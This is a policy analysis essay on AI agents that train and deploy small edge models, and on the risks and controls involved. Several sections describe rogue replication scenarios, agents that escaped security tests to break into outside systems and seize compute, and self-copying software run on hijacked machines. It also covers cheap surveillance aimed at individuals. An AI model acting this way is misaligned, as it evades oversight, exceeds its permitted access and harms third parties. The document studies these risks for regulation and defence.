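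Forecasts of slow progress have also been wrong. Cotra's January forecast proved too low within weeks, and Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 15% to 30% this year. Doubting that agents will be able to do an 80-hour software job by 2029 means expecting a trend that has so far sped up to slow down.

None of these forecasts is about when agents will be able to build and install edge AI systems by themselves. Most are about AI research, which is harder because it needs new ideas and huge amounts of compute, but easier because nearly all of it happens on computers. An AI system that could develop its own successor could surely train a network with 146,600 parameters, but it would still need someone to climb the pole and mount the camera. Agents could also fall well short of automating AI research and still build useful models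 for devices already in place, as long as a person had set the goal and labelled a set of test pictures.

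## What harm could follow, and what would limit it?

An agent that still needs a person to set its goal can do harm if that person wants it to, so the most immediate danger is cheap surveillance and weapons. Two other dangers don't require a malicious person. An agent that has escaped human control could use small devices to extend its reach, and forgotten devices could keep acting long after anyone needs them.

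### Cheap surveillance and weapons

A person could name a target, such as a face, a number plate or a type of vehicle, and an agent could gather and label pictures of it, train a detector and adapt it to run on a cheap chip. People would then put up the cameras or, in the worst case, connect the detector to a weapon. The surveillance version is much like the elk camera project with a different target. The evidence is indirect but fairly strong, because the methods that count auto-rickshaws in Bengaluru work the same way whatever they count.

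The main effect would be to make watching people cheaper. If a guard earns $20 an hour and can watch ten screens, watching 100 cameras day and night for three years would cost about $5.3 million in wages. At the $530 each from the earlier example, 100 cameras that analyse their own pictures would cost $53,000 over the same period, plus $460 for the agent's design. Wages have limited how many people a small organisation could watch, and this limit would largely disappear.

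Errors would limit such projects less than they limit disease screening, because an owner who doesn't care about harming strangers can tolerate a very poor detector. A camera that looks for one person among 10,000 passers-by and is right 99% of the time would flag about 100 strangers. A false elk alert affects the farmer who uses the detector, but these errors would affect the strangers, and a weapon could kill one of them.

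Agents may add little to what governments can already do, because governments have engineers and budgets. Governments and large companies can buy face recognition today, and ready-made detectors find people and cars without further training. In a weapon, the model is probably among the cheapest parts, and an agent that trains it has not supplied the others. Agents could make more difference to a stalker or a small armed group, because they save the most on projects that need only a few devices.

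AI companies also train their models to refuse harmful requests. But people have ordinary reasons to ask for a camera that recognises one particular car, and a model can't tell from the request alone whether the car belongs to the customer or to the customer's former wife.

### An agent outside human control

In 2024, METR analysed a scenario it calls rogue replication, in which a model gets loose through theft, a leak or deliberate release. The model earns money, buys hardware to run more copies of itself, and spreads the copies out so that the authorities can't easily find them all. METR found no decisive barrier to such a population growing large, although it was considering agents more capable than those of 2024. RepliBench tests most of the abilities required. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which draws on METR's work, also includes adapting to obstacles such as new security measures.

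Clark's prediction would add another step, in which the agent trains small models and gets them onto devices that sense or act for it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on how outsiders might detect a loss of control, includes physical infrastructure among the resources a runaway agent might accumulate. In its hypothetical example, an agent inside an AI company quietly gathers compute and money over several weeks.

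The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, names three conditions for losing control of an AI system. The system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability, and people must deploy it where it has the access to do so. In February, the report judged that current systems did not meet the first condition. They lost track of their progress on long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks for cloud computing.

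Part of that judgement is quickly becoming outdated. *The AI Risk Spectrum* put the time horizon needed for autonomous replication at weeks and GPT-5's at 2 hours and 17 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview later reached at least 16 hours, which is seven times as long but still well short of weeks.

A runaway agent might not need to rent computing power. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a prototype computer virus from researchers at the University of Toronto and other institutions. It runs its language models on the graphics processors of the computers it has infected, so no computing provider has it as a customer. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes people who release such software on purpose from agents that start copying themselves on their own initiative, and finds that the agents face additional barriers. In both cases, once the copies run on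 many machines in different places, there is no single point from which to shut them all down.

The small devices are the weakest part of this scenario because a model small enough to run on them can't reproduce a frontier agent's aims or abilities. A model with a trillion parameters would take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each, more than a million times what the MAX78000 chip can hold. A detector running on that chip can't plan or rebuild the agent that made it.

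But the detector would only have to sense, relay or act, for example by reporting that a door has opened or by closing a valve on command, while a large computer elsewhere did the planning. The objection is therefore right that small devices couldn't keep the agent running, but they could extend what it could sense and do. If the authorities shut down the large computer, the cameras would have no agent to report to. Until then, the agent could use them to learn things it couldn't learn online.

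New devices would still be a poor choice for an agent in hiding, because it would have to order parts, deal with contractors, and leave hardware on poles where anyone could find it. Phones and cameras that are already connected would give it more for less effort. Small custom systems could help an agent that had already escaped, but they are unlikely to enable the escape itself.

### The incidents of 2026

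AI companies' own agents have already entered other organisations' systems without permission. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped an internal security test and broke into Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of servers and exposed some private data, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July. In September, Anthropic disclosed its fourth case of a model entering outside systems, according to *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026). *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) also reports a case from Meta and an AISI study in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs.

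These cases are good evidence that agents will use openings nobody meant them to use, and that a developer may take days to notice. The July agents also took over computing power. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* that OpenAI "lost control of a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure".

The cases are much weaker evidence that an agent could set itself up on its own. They arose in tests, and OpenAI called its agents' actions a by-product of trying to solve the test. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* explains that in some cases, people had left a route to the internet open by mistake and had told the model it was in a simulation. None of these reports describes an agent that rented machines to keep itself running or put a model of its own on a device. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario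 Amodei, wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked machines.

### Devices that nobody remembers

A project can end without anyone switching off its devices. The farmer may sell his land, the company may close, or the owner may stop paying for the agent that kept the list of cameras. If a camera runs on a small solar cell, there isn't even an electricity bill to remind anyone that it exists. It keeps taking pictures, but nobody retrains its model or repairs its software.

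If installations continue at a steady rate, the number of such devices eventually settles at:

forgotten devices = devices installed per year × (years a device works − years anyone needs it)

If 1,000 cameras were installed each year, and each worked for ten years but was useful for only two, then after ten years 8,000 forgotten cameras would be running alongside 2,000 useful ones. Most of the forgotten cameras would be harmless, filming empty fields. Others might film a footpath that has since opened to the public, or close an irrigation valve based on the needs of a crop no longer grown there.

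Attackers can also take over forgotten devices. In 2016, malicious software called Mirai infected hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other devices, many of them still using factory passwords, and attackers used them to make major websites unreachable. Forgotten devices suit this purpose because nobody notices when they slow down or installs a fix.

As Mirai shows, careless owners and insecure gadgets were a problem long before AI agents. Many abandoned devices stop working on their own when a battery fails or a network closes. Agents would increase the number of devices and change who knows about them. When a company loses track of a sensor today, an engineer may remember building it, but if an agent designed and ordered the sensor, the only record may be in the agent's notes.

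*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a similar problem with software, in which copies of an agent that an organisation believes it has shut down keep running as a "shadow population". Their actions can still be traced to the organisation, although nobody there oversees them. Devices can be forgotten without malice or a more capable agent, so forgotten devices are probably the most likely of these harms and, individually, the mildest.

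### Why compute thresholds miss small models

Some of the best-known AI rules depend on how much computation went into training a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its developer, if training took more than 10^25 operations. The number for a training run has a simple upper limit:

operations = peak operations per second × seconds

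An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training, so a ten-hour run on one H100, like those in PostTrainBench, uses at most about 3.6 × 10^19 operations.

| Training | Operations | Times below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sea-ice network | about 6 × 10^16 | 170 million |
| Small language model, ten hours on an H100 | at most 3.6 × 10^19 | 280,000 |
| Base model with 4 billion parameters, trained on 36 trillion pieces of text | about 8.6 × 10^23 | 12 |

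The sea-ice estimate assumes about 6 billion operations per scene, three times that number in training, and 3.2 million scenes. The last row uses the common rule of six operations per parameter for each piece of text. It shows that the small language model would still be below the threshold if the base model's training were also counted.

Training many models wouldn't cross the regulatory threshold either, because it applies to each model separately. An agent could train 280,000 small language models for about $8 million without any of them coming near the threshold.

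Lowering the threshold far enough to cover small models wouldn't make sense either. A desktop card like the RTX 4090 can do 3.6 × 10^19 operations in two and a half days, so the rule would apply to students and people with gaming computers. Training compute roughly measures how capable a general model is. Small models are less capable, but their danger comes from what people or agents connect them to.

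The AI Act also has rules that depend on how a system is used, including rules on identifying people by their faces, and these can apply to small models. They bind the companies that supply such systems and the organisations that use them. The Act doesn't cover systems built only for military purposes.

### Checking who rents compute

In mid-November 2026, the Commerce Department released a rule to stop Chinese companies from remotely using advanced chips they aren't allowed to buy, McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports. It is the closest thing the United States has to an identity rule for compute, though that isn't its purpose. The rule applies to companies that supply the chips and to data centres that hold them, including those abroad. It covers service to companies from 22 countries, including China, Russia and Iran, according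 to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026).

According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule requires a licence when those companies can access more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" in one data centre or several linked ones. A chip's total is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 has about 15,800 units (989 × 16), so an agent renting one is far below the threshold, which equals about 760 H100s.

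Suppliers also have to ask whether a foreign data centre's customers come from the listed countries, and a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign, so some data centres may start to question small customers too. But the rule is designed to check a customer's nationality and ownership, not whether a person controls the account.

Its legal basis is also open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had previously advised that providing computing power was not subject to export rules, and had supported a bill to give it the authority to regulate it. That bill, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House of Representatives in January but had not passed the Senate by mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. It lapses if the Senate doesn't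 pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The Cloud Security Act, which two congressmen introduced in June, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

A law aimed at small models would have to make every provider identify every customer, even for one GPU. It would stop an agent that has a cryptocurrency wallet and no person behind it, and could give investigators a customer's name after a case of illegal surveillance. It would not stop a stalker with a valid passport, an agent that uses its owner's account, or software that runs on hijacked machines.

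The financial cost would be small. If a check cost the provider $2, it would add 8% to a first bill of $25 and nothing to later ones. The greater burden would fall on people without accepted documents, who might lose access, and on researchers with good reasons to keep their work private.

### Limits on agents and names behind them

Owners can limit their agents without waiting for a law. Reid and colleagues list caps on an agent's total spending, resource use and number of copies. Such caps bind only the organisations that adopt them. Because small models cost so little, caps on running time, the number of machines and access to devices would be more useful than a cap on spending.

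American banks now limit how long their own agents can work and which systems the agents can reach, according to Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026). They also need to record what an agent did and whether a person approved it. Banks had already blocked outside agents from making transactions in customers' accounts. That block stops a runaway agent with a stolen login, but it also prevents customers from having an agent pay for GPU time from their accounts.

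Requiring a person's approval also slows the work. An owner who takes half a day to answer each of ten requests adds five days to a job that needs ten hours of training.

Named responsibility would go further by linking every agent to a person or company. Many agents have no such link that outsiders can check. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Technical standards for such links exist, but no widely trusted body issues identities to agents. An agent run on a private computer has no obvious body to issue its identity, and nobody can make its owner join a voluntary scheme.

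Holding a named person responsible would therefore catch careless owners more often than determined criminals. It would still help with forgotten devices, because anyone who found a strange camera on a pole would know whom to call. Honest users would lose some anonymity and might have to pay for an agent's mistakes.

Records also help investigators find the cause of a failure when no agent is involved. After technical failures in November at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and other organisations, the US homeland security secretary repeated a contact's theory that a superintelligence could be responsible. According to IBTimes UK, investigations pointed to a router installation, a software bug and a lack of network capacity.

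### Signed software and permission that expires

A device that accepts only signed software protects its owner against a runaway agent trying to replace its model. The manufacturer sets this restriction when it designs the device, and it then applies to everyone who tries to install software. It doesn't stop an agent that the owner has given the signing key, or one that buys blank boards and writes all the software itself.

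Locking devices to signed software hinders hobbyists and repairers. The elk camera's researchers had to write their own software for its radio, which a locked device would not have allowed. If a manufacturer closes and its key is lost, nobody can repair the software on its devices, so signing can leave more devices abandoned. Manufacturers could avoid both problems by letting owners add their own keys.

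A device could also require a signed permission to keep working, which its owner would have to renew, say, every 90 days. In the example with 1,000 new cameras a year, about 250 forgotten cameras would be running at any time instead of 8,000. But a farmer who missed the renewal date would lose his elk alarm, perhaps in the week the herd arrived. Stopping a pump controller could be more dangerous than letting it run, so it would need to switch to a safe basic mode instead.

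### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers many of the devices themselves. It applies to manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU that connect, directly or indirectly, to another device or network, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act*. An elk camera with a radio would fall under the Act if somebody sold it in the EU, but not if a farmer built it for his own fields.

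The Act's reporting rules have applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours, and a full notification within 72 hours, of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product or that a severe security incident has occurred. The final report on a flaw is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and the report on an incident within a month, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. Most other duties, including those on secure design, start on 11 December 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

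These duties should make it harder to hijack new devices and easier to learn of attacks on old ones. They don't stop someone from using a securely built camera to spy on people, because the Act covers a product's security rather than its owner's intentions.

The Act also leaves a gap for forgotten devices. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that products sold before 11 December 2027 are mostly exempt unless someone modifies them substantially. The reporting duty also covers these older products and continues after the support period, when the duty to deal with flaws ends. A manufacturer may therefore have to report an attack on an old camera without having to fix the camera.

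An agent that converted an old elk camera to detect people would change the camera's intended purpose, which the Act counts as a substantial modification. Anyone who then sold the camera would have to meet the full rules.

For honest makers, the main burden is being ready to report problems quickly. Someone who sells 20 cameras designed by an agent must be able to send a warning within 24 hours, even on weekends, although small firms can't be fined under the Act for missing that first deadline. Many makers don't know the rules yet. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Act, though Greenbone sells security products and benefits from alarm about the rules.

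An AI agent can't be a manufacturer in the legal sense. If it designs a camera and sells it through a company, the company has the manufacturer's duties. If it sells the camera under a false name, the authorities can take the product off the market, but there is nobody they can fine or order to repair the cameras already in use.
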